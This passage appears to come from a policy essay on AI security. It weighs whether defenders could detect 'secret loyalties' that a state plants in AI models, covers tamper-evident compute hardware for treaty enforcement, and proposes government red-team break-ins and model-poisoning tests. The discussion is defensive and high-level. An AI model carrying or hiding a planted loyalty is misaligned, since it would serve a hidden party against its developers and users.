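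The two sides are partly answering different questions. The hopeful arguments mostly compare secret loyalties with accidental misalignment and are about whether defenders can find a planted behaviour, while the doubts are about whether defenders can keep a state out. A state might well get into a company and still fail to keep a loyalty hidden for years, especially if it can't reach the company's records.

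Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes a related proposal for chips that would help enforce AI treaties. Ansari thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals that international nuclear inspectors use, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. But the tools that would matter most, including cryptographic proof of training, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough machines.

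Controlled tests of such attacks would provide better evidence for either side. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to attempt break-ins at AI companies while specialist firms try to poison models on separate test systems, starting with one or two companies that volunteer. They cite a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the results helped lead to what later became US Cyber Command.
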